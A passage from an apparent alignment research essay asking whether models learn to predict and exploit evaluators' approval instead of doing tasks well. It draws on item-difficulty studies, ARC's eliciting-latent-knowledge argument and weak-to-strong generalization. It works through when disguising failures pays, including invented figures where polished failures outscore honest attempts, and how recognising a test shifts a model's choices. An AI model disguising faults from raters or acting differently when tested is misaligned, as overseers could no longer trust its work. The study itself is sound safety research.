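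Pretraining a language model on human text resembles Maia's training on human moves, and post-training it on correct answers is closer to Leela's training to win, so the chess results can't settle how well a language model predicts people. Those results also concern groups of players with similar ratings, and even Maia-2 fails to predict almost half of the moves. Some of these misses must be noise, since players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, but nobody can tell how many without a measured noise ceiling.

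### Which questions students get wrong

Exams are somewhat closer to evaluation, though a candidate solves a problem while a rater checks someone else's solution. Exam boards test questions on real candidates and record how difficult each one is, so researchers can check whether a model can predict what people find difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 language models the questions and correct answers from four exams and had them estimate how difficult each question would be for students. The researchers scored the estimates by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

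| Exam | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| All four | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Noise in the difficulty data explains little of this weak performance. More than 300 medical students answered each medical question, enough to estimate its difficulty to within a few percentage points. The SAT questions are labeled only easy, medium or hard, but a perfect difficulty ranking would still have a correlation of about 0.94 with those labels if the three groups were equal in size.

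The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Advanced models rated questions as easier than students found them, and their estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results. Combining models therefore had mixed effects. On SAT mathematics, pooling the 14 best raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. On the medical exam, adding even one model to the best one made the estimates worse.

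When the models took the exams themselves, over 90% of them correctly answered 70% of the medical questions that students had found hardest. Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its score by less than one percentage point, and GPT-5 only fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics. Playing a weak, average or strong student sometimes improved a model's estimates of question difficulty and sometimes didn't. Averaging the estimates from all the roles and the ordinary prompt did help, raising GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1 from 0.44 to 0.51. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to random errors cancelling out, because the models were clearly not simulating students of different abilities.

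The paper attributes the overall pattern to the curse of knowledge. That is plausible, but every model saw the correct answer before giving an estimate, so even a model that could not have solved the question had the knowledge that causes this bias in people. GPT-5 also had the best result of any model on the medical exam, which does not fit the idea that capability itself is the obstacle.

### Results from 2026

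Later models have not clearly improved on this. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could label 217 reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4's labels had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true labels, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 called 92% of the medium questions easy and recognised only 5% of the hard ones as hard. However, a model can badly misjudge the level of difficulty and still get the order roughly right. GPT-5.2 also recognised very few hard questions, but its rank correlation was 0.48, which is not meaningfully different from GPT-4.1's 0.50 on 217 questions.

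More reasoning did not help either. GPT-5 ranked the questions better at its lowest reasoning setting (0.52) than at its default (0.46), much as Maia did better without search. The best predictor, at 0.63, was ConvBERT, a small language model that Wang and colleagues trained on about a thousand questions of known difficulty.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for large models. Claude Opus 5 rated the difficulty of each question once, and the rank correlation was 0.44 on 201 medical licensing questions and 0.49 on 158 questions from an exam for physician assistants. Li and colleagues' best result on the full set of 667 licensing questions, from which the 201 come, was GPT-5's 0.36 with the ordinary prompt, or 0.39 when they averaged its estimates over all the roles. With so few questions,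 the new figures could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, but they are a reason to doubt that models simply get worse at predicting difficulty as they become more capable.

In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 42 models, including GPT-5.5, the harder task of predicting how well each question in a reading exam separates strong students from weak ones, which requires knowing how the two groups differ. Among questions written for the same level of English, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.01, and the best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached only 0.17. The researchers did slightly better (0.23) when they had the models answer the questions and treated the answers as if they came from students. But that correlation came mainly from differences between the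 models, and instructing them to act as weaker or stronger students contributed little.

Short instructions of that kind may be a poor way to make a model act as a student. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was given profiles of what particular students knew. The questions that were then hard for GPT-4 matched those that were hard for real students. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports encouraging results from fine-tuning models to answer like students of varying ability, though the results are not yet good enough for high-stakes exams. Maia and ConvBERT also succeeded because of data about the people they had to predict. A model in reinforcement learning also receives many verdicts from its own evaluators, but those verdicts train it to earn approval rather than to predict it.

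### How much simulation an exploit needs

Exploiting an evaluator is much easier than simulating one. A model only has to predict which of its few candidate answers the evaluator would rate highest. Even a human simulator, a system that reports what a human observer would believe rather than what is true, only has to reproduce the observer's conclusions.

Comparing questions also seems to be easier for models than rating them. Xiong and colleagues had six open models rate the difficulty of individual questions from two exams, and separately pick which of two questions would be harder for the candidates. They combined the comparisons into a single scale with the Bradley-Terry model. The comparisons gave a better ranking than the ratings in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. For the best model, Gemma 4, the correlation on the medical licensing exam rose from 0.35 to 0.42.

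Gemma 4's individual comparisons were right only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but its accuracy rose above 80% for the pairs that differed most in difficulty. If the same holds for approval, the model would make most of its mistakes when choosing between answers that raters approve almost equally often, where a wrong choice lowers approval very little.

Ranking also avoids part of the curse of knowledge. Suppose again that a model has a w of 0.5, and that it has three candidate answers:

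| Candidate | Raters who would approve | Raters who would approve with full information | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flaw well hidden | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrong, flaw easier to see | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Right, but clumsily written | 70% | 100% | 85% |

All three forecasts are far off, but the model still ranks the two wrong answers correctly because the bias halves both of their figures. It wrongly expects raters to prefer the right answer to the one with the well-hidden flaw. A bias like this would therefore protect evaluators on tasks where the model has a right answer to offer. On tasks that are too hard for the model, where all its candidates are flawed, it would still choose the one whose flaw is best hidden. This assumes that w is the same for every candidate. If the model overestimated raters' ability to see some flaws more than others, it could misrank the wrong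 answers too.

A model can choose an exploitable answer only if it has thought of one. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models wrote wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions. The options were mathematically valid but did not reflect students' actual misconceptions. A model with this weakness might recognise which of two errors would fool a person, yet rarely produce such an error on purpose. Trial and error in training could compensate if the model sometimes produces such errors by accident.

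## Is predicting approval easier than doing the task well?

In training, a model tends to learn whichever way of earning approval is easiest to learn. So a model that simulates people badly could still come to rely on predicting approval if doing the task well were even harder to learn. The best-known analysis comparing the two is a thought experiment about a system that has to report what it knows.

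### The vault and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and so many locks, traps and other devices that only an AI system can operate them. The system includes a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video people like. But some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and their predicted videos look just as good.

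The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, since it correctly predicts what the camera shows afterwards. The developers add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can label the right answers only in situations they understand, such as a clumsy theft in plain view. The developers train the reporter on those labels and hope it will also answer honestly about situations nobody understands.

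Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the points where the diamond is and reports whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that. If a robber has fed the camera a false picture and taken the diamond, the direct translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

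### What the labels can tell apart

If people label only situations they fully understand and make no mistakes, the two reporters give the same answers in training and get the same score, so the labels provide no reason to prefer either.

A single labelling mistake breaks the tie. Suppose that in one of 1,000 labelled cases, a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake and the labeller misses it. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 999, so selecting on score alone favours the simulator. This applies only to mistakes that follow from what the labeller saw, because a random slip would count against both reporters.

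Training also tends to favour some solutions over others that score equally well, for instance because they are simpler. Christiano and colleagues point out that if this tendency favours the direct translator, it can outweigh a small number of labelling mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mismatch with a label counts as much in training as 20 units of extra complexity, and that the translator is 500 units simpler than the simulator. Training then favours the translator as long as it mismatches fewer than 25 labels. If the simulator is simpler, training favours it even when the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider this tendency a more fundamental obstacle than labelling errors, which they think developers could reduce. For example, an AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and the developers could drop the question if the labeller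 then became unsure.

Better labels do not remove the problem. A person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the watcher would not match those labels. But a reporter that simulates a far more careful person, who checks for every trick that a human could think of, would match them all. It would fail only on tricks that no human could think of, and no human can label those. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), says the group suspects that better data alone will not be enough and that training must also take account of the model's internal structure.

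### Which is simpler and which is faster

The human simulator is more complex than its short instruction, "say what a person would believe", suggests. It needs a whole human picture of the world and the ability to draw conclusions from evidence as people do, which is itself hard to learn. The direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's calculations. A developer could try to favour the direct translator by penalising complexity in training.

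Christiano and colleagues reply that the comparison depends on the size of the predictor, and that beyond some point the simulator would be simpler. The simulator's complexity depends only on how humans picture the world, so it stays the same however capable the system becomes. The translator's complexity grows as the predictor's picture of the world becomes less like ours. If the predictor represents solid objects, a short rule can count the people in a room. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the rule gets longer with each layer. They see no obvious limit to this growth, though they admit that the physics example is not very realistic.

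Their argument about speed is similar but less conclusive. The simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for each question, whereas the translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already made, so a penalty on computing time might favour the translator. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, looking it up is slow too, and the human reasoning behind an ordinary answer may be quite short. The penalty would work if the training questions required so much human reasoning that looking up the answer was quicker. Christiano and colleagues do not know how to write such questions, but they cannot rule out that such questions exist.

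They also considered penalties that target other differences between the reporters, and the contest in early 2022 produced more. The contest drew 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Winning proposals had to survive every counterexample known at the time, but the organisers then found new counterexamples to them. The first three proposals in the table come from the original report and the last two from the contest.

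| Proposal | Why it might work against the simulator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise use of the predictor's last steps | The simulator needs the finished video, but the predictor represents the theft earlier | It can be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
| Penalise reporters that would work with many predictors | The simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with almost any predictor | A reporter can be built to work with one predictor only and still simulate a person |
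| Penalise inconsistent answers about similar situations | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A reporter can learn answers that pass whatever consistency checks people can apply |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | The simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" once a thief is too quick for the camera | A tiny change inside the predictor can stand for a large change in the world |
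| Reward answers that help another AI system with its task | Facts about what really happened are useful | A reporter can pack useful information into arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot check |

These counterexamples show only that a penalty could fail. ARC deliberately looks for the worst case, and says that such situations may or may not come up in practice. The counterexamples all apply at once only if the predictor's picture of the world is far larger than the human one and organised very differently. This may not be true of a system with roughly human abilities, so the direct translator could well be simpler than the human simulator there. If so, developers could see honest reports from one generation of models after another and still get a human simulator once a system's concepts were different enough from human ones.

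Systems trained on human text might reach that point earlier. A language model learns a good deal about how people think during pretraining, so a reporter attached to it would not have to learn human reasoning from scratch. Christiano and colleagues think that if developers train the predictor and the reporter together, the reporter will almost inevitably reuse this knowledge. How much this helps depends on how good the knowledge is, and the experiments with exam questions suggest that models are rather poor at representing people who know less than the models do.

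### Strong students with weak teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, bears on the same comparison. The researchers had small language models label data for much larger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's predictions, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

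They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the comparison model 90%, the share is 0.5. If the student copied its supervisor perfectly, the share would be 0.

Almost every student did better than its supervisor, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, and almost nothing with the weakest supervisor. Students recovered least, usually about 10%, when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. This task is a form of approval prediction, because the correct labels are people's choices.

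The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a student that copies none of its mistakes can agree with it on at most 70%. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so some of it must have been agreement on wrong answers. When the student was far larger than its supervisor, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. It seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, this kind of training should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

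But larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did. This was surprising, because training rewarded students only for matching the supervisor, and larger models have more capacity to learn the supervisor's quirks. Adding a training term that favoured the student's confidence in its own answers reduced the copying further. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

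In these experiments, doing the task well was easier to learn than predicting the evaluator, even though the students were trained to predict the evaluator, and the difference was greater for larger students. The argument about simplicity implies the opposite trend for very capable systems. The two don't contradict each other, since GPT-4 and the smaller models in its family may be far below the capability level at which a simulator becomes simpler. The supervisors' mistakes also differed from human mistakes in an important way.

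Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate how easily models will copy their supervisors' mistakes. The student models had learned to predict human text in pretraining, but they had not been trained to predict the mistakes of small models, which supervised them in the experiments. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's.

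Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of mistake matters by comparing sets of labels that were wrong equally often. In one experiment on science questions, they flipped correct labels at random, and students became much more accurate than their labels because random mistakes largely cancel out. In another version, the supervisor used a subset of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its judgments exactly. Those students hardly improved on their supervisor. Burns and colleagues then made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer. The average share of the gap recovered dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even the extra confidence term raised it only to about 0.05.

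Whether a student learns the task or the evaluator therefore depends on how easy the evaluator's mistakes are to predict, and these experiments don't show how easy human mistakes are to predict. The weak results on exam difficulty are some evidence that they are not easy to predict, but most of those tests gave the models instructions instead of training them on people's answers. Burns and colleagues suggest checking more directly by having people, such as third-graders, supervise a strong model. If larger students also shared fewer of the children's mistakes, the warning would be much weaker.

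### Three kinds of task

The reporter in the vault only has to translate what the predictor already represents. On most tasks a model also has to produce the work, and a simple calculation shows how the difficulty of doing so affects how much it can gain by predicting approval.

Let g be the share of the model's attempts that are good, and let k be the share of answers that the evaluator checks thoroughly. Suppose that a thorough check catches every fault, that a quick look passes a share u₀ of the failures that the model leaves as they are, and that it passes a larger share u₁ of the failures that the model has made to look good. Suppose also that the evaluator always approves good work. Disguising its failures then raises the model's approval rate by

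(1 − g) × (1 − k) × (u₁ − u₀).

The first factor is large when good work is hard for the model to produce. The second is large when checking takes a lot of time or effort, since evaluators tend to skip such checks. The third measures how much harder faults are to see when the model disguises them, which depends on how well it predicts what a hurried evaluator will miss (or on what it has learned by trial and error). Because the factors are multiplied together, the model gains little from disguising faults if any factor is close to zero.

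The numbers in the table are invented. In every row a quick look passes 30% of plain failures and 80% of disguised ones.

| Task | Good attempts (g) | Thorough checks (k) | Gain from disguise | False approvals among all approvals, with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, never checked | 98% | 0% | 1.0 points | 2% |
| Hard, usually checked | 30% | 95% | 1.8 points | 9% |
| Hard, rarely checked | 30% | 10% | 31.5 points | 63% |
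| Beyond the model, rarely checked | 0% | 10% | 45.0 points | 100% |

On an easy task, such as correcting the spelling in a short letter, the easiest way for a model to win approval is to do the task well. This hardly changes if nobody checks the work or the evaluator is easy to fool, because the model has few failures to disguise.

On a hard but checkable task, such as writing a program that already has a full set of tests, how much a model gains by making failures look good depends on whether the evaluator does the checking. When the evaluator usually checks, the gain is small. If the work of disguising failures lowered the share of good attempts from 30% to 28%, the model would earn slightly less approval than before. When thorough checks are rare, the model could earn more approval by not trying to solve the problem. An honest attempt would earn approval about 49% of the time, and a polished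 failure 72%.

If the model cannot do the task at all, every approval it gets is mistaken, so training can reinforce only the appearance of success, whatever the evaluator intends. The model also has no correct answer to abandon in favor of one more likely to be approved. Wen and colleagues seem to have created this situation by accident in their experiment with shortened stories.

An evaluator can also approve honest admissions of failure, but this works well only where answers are easy to check. With thorough checks on 95% of answers, a disguised failure passes 4% of the time, so approving slightly more than 4% of admissions makes honesty the better choice on impossible tasks. With checks on only 10% of answers, the evaluator would have to approve more than 72% of admissions. A model that could solve a hard task 30% of the time would then get more approval by claiming it couldn't do the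 task than by making an honest attempt.

A more capable model has a higher g on any given task, so it gains less from disguising its faults if nothing else changes. But developers also give more capable models harder work, including work that is hard for people to check. The gain from disguise can therefore stay the same or grow as models improve, especially if they also get better at predicting which faults people will miss.

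## Does skill at predicting people's judgments rise with general capability?

Larger models usually predict people's answers better than smaller ones do, but how much better depends on what people are judging. The argument's third premise is true only if this improvement extends to raters' verdicts on a model's own work, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for opinion surveys.

### Predicting how a group will answer

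*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 existing datasets into one test of how well models predict the way groups of people answer questions. The questions cover political opinions, gambles, moral dilemmas, personality, factual puzzles and jokes, and the respondents came from more than 130 countries. A model receives a question, its answer options and a short description of the group, such as US workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and predicts what share of the group chose each option. The researchers tested 45 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (network weights).

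They measured error by the share of answers that would have to move to another option before the forecast matched what people chose. The score compares this distance with that of an even split between the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / even split's distance).

In an invented example, the model's forecast is half as far off as the even split, so it scores 50.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D | Distance |
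|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 55% | 25% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Even split | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 30 points |
| Model's forecast | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 15 points |

The benchmark itself divides by the even split's average distance over a whole dataset. People sometimes split evenly on a question, which makes the distance for that question zero, and the formula can't divide by zero.

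Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80. On average, its forecasts misplaced 19% of answers, compared with 35% for an even split. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, and 34 of the 45 models scored below 20. Ten did worse than the even split, which is an easy baseline because it uses no knowledge of people. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) still cites 40.80 as the level of the best current models.

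Models predict smaller groups and individuals less accurately than larger populations. On questions where demographic groups differed most, five leading models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when they predicted one such group instead of the whole population. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models reproduce a group's answers far better than those of any individual in it.

### Size, reasoning and instruction tuning

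Hu and colleagues describe the gains from size as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of a model's size adds roughly the same number of points. The table shows this for two model families, before and after instruction tuning (the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant).

| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 8.84 | −12.04 |
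| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | not tested | 28.40 |

Most of the growth is in the right-hand column, for the tuned models. Among the pretrained models, Qwen gains less than 5 points from a 24-fold increase in size, and Llama gets slightly worse. The researchers used the probabilities that pretrained models gave to each answer letter, but had the tuned models write out percentages. Small models may be bad at writing sensible percentages, so some of the growth may have little to do with understanding people.

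Longer reasoning made almost no difference. More reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by 1.2 points, while a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens lowered Claude's by 1.3. Instructions to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points. In the results on exam difficulty and chess, extra reasoning or search did not help either. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning is a poor match for answers that people give by rule of thumb.

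The effect of instruction tuning depended on how much people agreed. The study compared 13 pretrained models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by entropy, from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when answers are evenly spread. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly a 76–24 split on a two-option question, and above that tuning made forecasts worse. A statistical analysis attributed a gain of 6.5 points to tuning's direct effect, probably because tuned models follow instructions better. It attributed a loss of 1.7 points to their narrower forecasts.

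That loss may matter little if a model only has to rank its candidate answers, because a model that forecasts 95% when the true probability is 70% still picks the right one. It would matter more if the model had to decide whether a risky answer was worth trying.

### What a correlation across models can show

Hu and colleagues compared SimBench scores for eight of the models with their results on public tests of capability. The correlation was 0.939 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Because the comparison covers only eight models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.34 to 0.89 for the mathematics test. It is therefore far from certain that knowledge matters more than mathematical skill.

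Even a precise correlation would not show that capability causes the skill. Models with high MMLU-Pro scores also tend to be larger, trained on more text and more carefully post-trained, and any of these could raise both scores. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gained 15 points on SimBench from instruction tuning, which probably taught it few new facts about people.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, came closer to a controlled experiment. They tested 85 pretrained models that shared one architecture and one collection of web text and differed only in size and amount of training. They then fitted a scaling law to the best models at each level of computing:

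log(error) ≈ β × log(computing) + α,

where a negative β means that error falls as computing grows. The fit explained 97% of the variation in error for choices in psychology experiments and 85% for answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. It also explained 88% for a task in which models used people's earlier answers to forecast their answers in 2019. Because the researchers held the architecture and the text collection fixed, this is good evidence that more computing causes better prediction. It doesn't show that better reasoning is the reason, since a model with more training has also read more about people.

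These models had at most 12 billion parameters, so Ziems and colleagues also examined 35 open pretrained models with up to 70 billion. General benchmark performance explained 60% of the variation in how well these models predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 6% for Pakistanis' opinions. The link was generally stronger for places whose large cities appeared more often in a sample of training text (a rank correlation of 0.8). For Canada, accuracy correlated most strongly with scores on tests of everyday common sense, and least with scores on programming tests. Success at predicting a population's opinions therefore seems to depend heavily on how much the training text covers that population. Raters who write in English and resemble the people who post reviews and complaints online are probably among the easier evaluators for models to learn about.

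The paper's forecasts for much larger models are less secure. Its estimate that 83 times as much computing would bring the error for Myanmar close to zero assumes that the error keeps falling in a straight line. If the slope of −0.25 in that calculation is instead the β of the scaling law above, that much computing would still leave about a third of the error.

### Judgments that size does not make predictable

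Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve prediction on at least a third of the psychology tasks. Several of these tasks involve risky choices or applying lessons from one task to a related one. To check whether the models just lacked examples, the researchers fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experimental data. On four of the five tasks that had scaled worst, the largest models still had no significant advantage over the smallest. On the fifth, which compared people with different attitudes to delayed rewards, larger models began to predict better, so the models had probably lacked information about the participants in that experiment.

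Models had similar weak spots on SimBench. They predicted stated opinions better than responses to gambles and moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracy theories and how funny a joke is, even the best models often did worse than a guess that divides people equally among the possible answers. Rating jokes is the closest of these to an evaluator's work, because people are judging something that somebody else wrote.

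Newer and larger models sometimes do worse. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the small GPT-4.1 Nano simulated people's attitudes and behaviour better than the full GPT-4.1, and extended reasoning did not improve GPT-5. The paper suggests that larger models may portray people as too rational and too alike. All nine models tested in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) also showed too little variety, leaving out some survey answers that real respondents give.

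These failures concern people who use shortcuts, take odd risks or hold unusual views. Evaluators' errors often come from shortcuts too, such as passing a summary because it is mostly right. More capable models may therefore get better at predicting sound verdicts but improve less at predicting mistaken ones.

### Which of two answers people prefer

Reward models offer a more direct test, because they learn from choices between two answers. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Users' votes indicated the better answer in each pair. On new pairs from the same source, accuracy rose with both model size and the amount of training.

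The benefit transferred unevenly to other tests. On tests with an objectively right answer, such as mathematics or coding, the largest model kept improving with more data, while the smallest did not improve on any. Models of every size became better at rejecting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. But more data did not help models of any size predict which of two answers chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 had preferred, and the 72-billion-parameter model was not noticeably better at this than the 7-billion-parameter one.

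Wang and colleagues trace part of this to length. Early in training, the models agreed with the voters on 82% of pairs where the voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more training, the models relied less on length. Many chatbot users favour long answers with headings and lists, so a reward model that gets better at judging content could get worse at predicting those users' preferences. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, but more data still brought no improvement.

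These models were trained to predict the votes of Stack Exchange users, then tested on other people's judgments. The researchers also fine-tuned them on about 800,000 comparisons from a public preference dataset, which brought their training closer to the test conditions. The table shows their accuracy after this fine-tuning, corrected for style. The last two rows are averages of eight and three tests, respectively.

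| Task | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the answer that chatbot users preferred | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Pick the answer that GPT-4 labelled more helpful | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| Pick the objectively right answer | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Reject a subtly flawed answer | 83.6% | 85.5% |

A tenfold increase in size added about 2 points for predicting human preferences and 5 for identifying right answers. The comparison is imperfect because users disagree with each other, so the highest achievable score in the first row may be well below 100%. Still, the larger gain is in recognising good work, which helps to predict raters only to the extent that they recognise it too.

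### Tracking what the evaluator does not know

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether someone can set aside their own knowledge when predicting another person. In one such story, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to a shelf. A reader who can track beliefs knows that Anna will look in the drawer. Similarly, predicting the judgment of a rater who sees only a tidy summary of what a program did requires setting aside whatever the summary leaves out.

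Current evaluations of human simulation include tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. *Socio-Foundation* (2026) compares models including GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, some of which test reasoning about what others believe and what information they have access to. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes belief tracking in the SOUL-Index, 23 tasks that also cover conversation, social skills, role play and judging answers.

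A model can score high on such an index without tracking beliefs well. When Zhou and colleagues trained small models on one of the five skill areas at a time, each did best in its own area and typically much worse in the others. They also trained their final model on the training portions of the belief tests, so its results can't show whether belief tracking develops as a by-product of general capability. A better test would be to give a series of general models stories in which the evaluator misses something the model can see.

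### Training on people's behaviour

Researchers have also trained language models to predict people rather than to give good answers, as Maia's developers did with a chess engine. The best-known result is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In *Centaur*, they present it as a model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts choices in such experiments well, but questions whether this shows that it shares mechanisms with the human mind.

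The more serious doubt is whether the skill carries over to new tasks, since a forecast of approval can be useful whatever mechanism produces it. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.54, better than the 1.21 of the pretrained model it came from but only about half the 16.56 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Minitaur, the 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, scored 14.50 and beat both the pretrained and the tuned Llama of its size. Training on laboratory choices thus helped with other kinds of question, but Centaur scored lower than Minitaur despite being larger.

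Broader training data seem to help more. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and published experimental results. Chiron predicted individuals' answers with 50.4% accuracy across 29 domains, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general models. In simulated experiments, its estimates of the size of a treatment's effect were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the general models. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites a review of over 100 simulation studies, which found that general models commonly get the direction of such effects right but the size wrong.

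Targeted training can also make up for a large difference in size. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a specialised 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.7 on the SOUL-Index, slightly above Claude Opus 5 at 64.9. But the specialised model that Zhou and colleagues had released a few months earlier scored only 58.8 in the same comparison, so a strong general model can also beat a specialist. The 9-billion-parameter model's clearest lead was in conversation, which is only weak evidence that it predicts verdicts better.

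The developers of these specialised models ran most of the comparisons themselves, often against weak alternatives. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind mainly used other language models and simple guesses for comparison. But if even part of the advantage is real, general benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model predicts its evaluators. A modest model with plenty of data on a group of raters could predict their judgments better than a much more capable model without that data.

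## What does awareness of being trained or tested add?

A model can learn what people like from reviews and forum arguments without knowing anything about itself. But it can use what it has learned about a group of raters only if it realises that they will judge its work, which requires situational awareness. One part of situational awareness is evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that the present input is a test.

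### Knowing who is judging

Suppose a model can submit either of two programs. One is tidy but fails on unusual inputs, and the other is correct but cluttered. Each program's chance of approval depends on whether a hurried rater or a set of hidden tests scores it. The numbers are invented.

| Program | Approval by a hurried rater | Approval by hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy but faulty | 80% | 10% |
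| Correct but cluttered | 60% | 95% |

Let q be the probability the model assigns to being graded by hidden tests. Its forecast of approval is 0.80 − 0.70q for the tidy program and 0.60 + 0.35q for the correct one, so the correct program has the higher forecast once q is above about 19%. Two models that know raters and tests equally well would therefore choose differently if one put q at 10% and the other at 50%.

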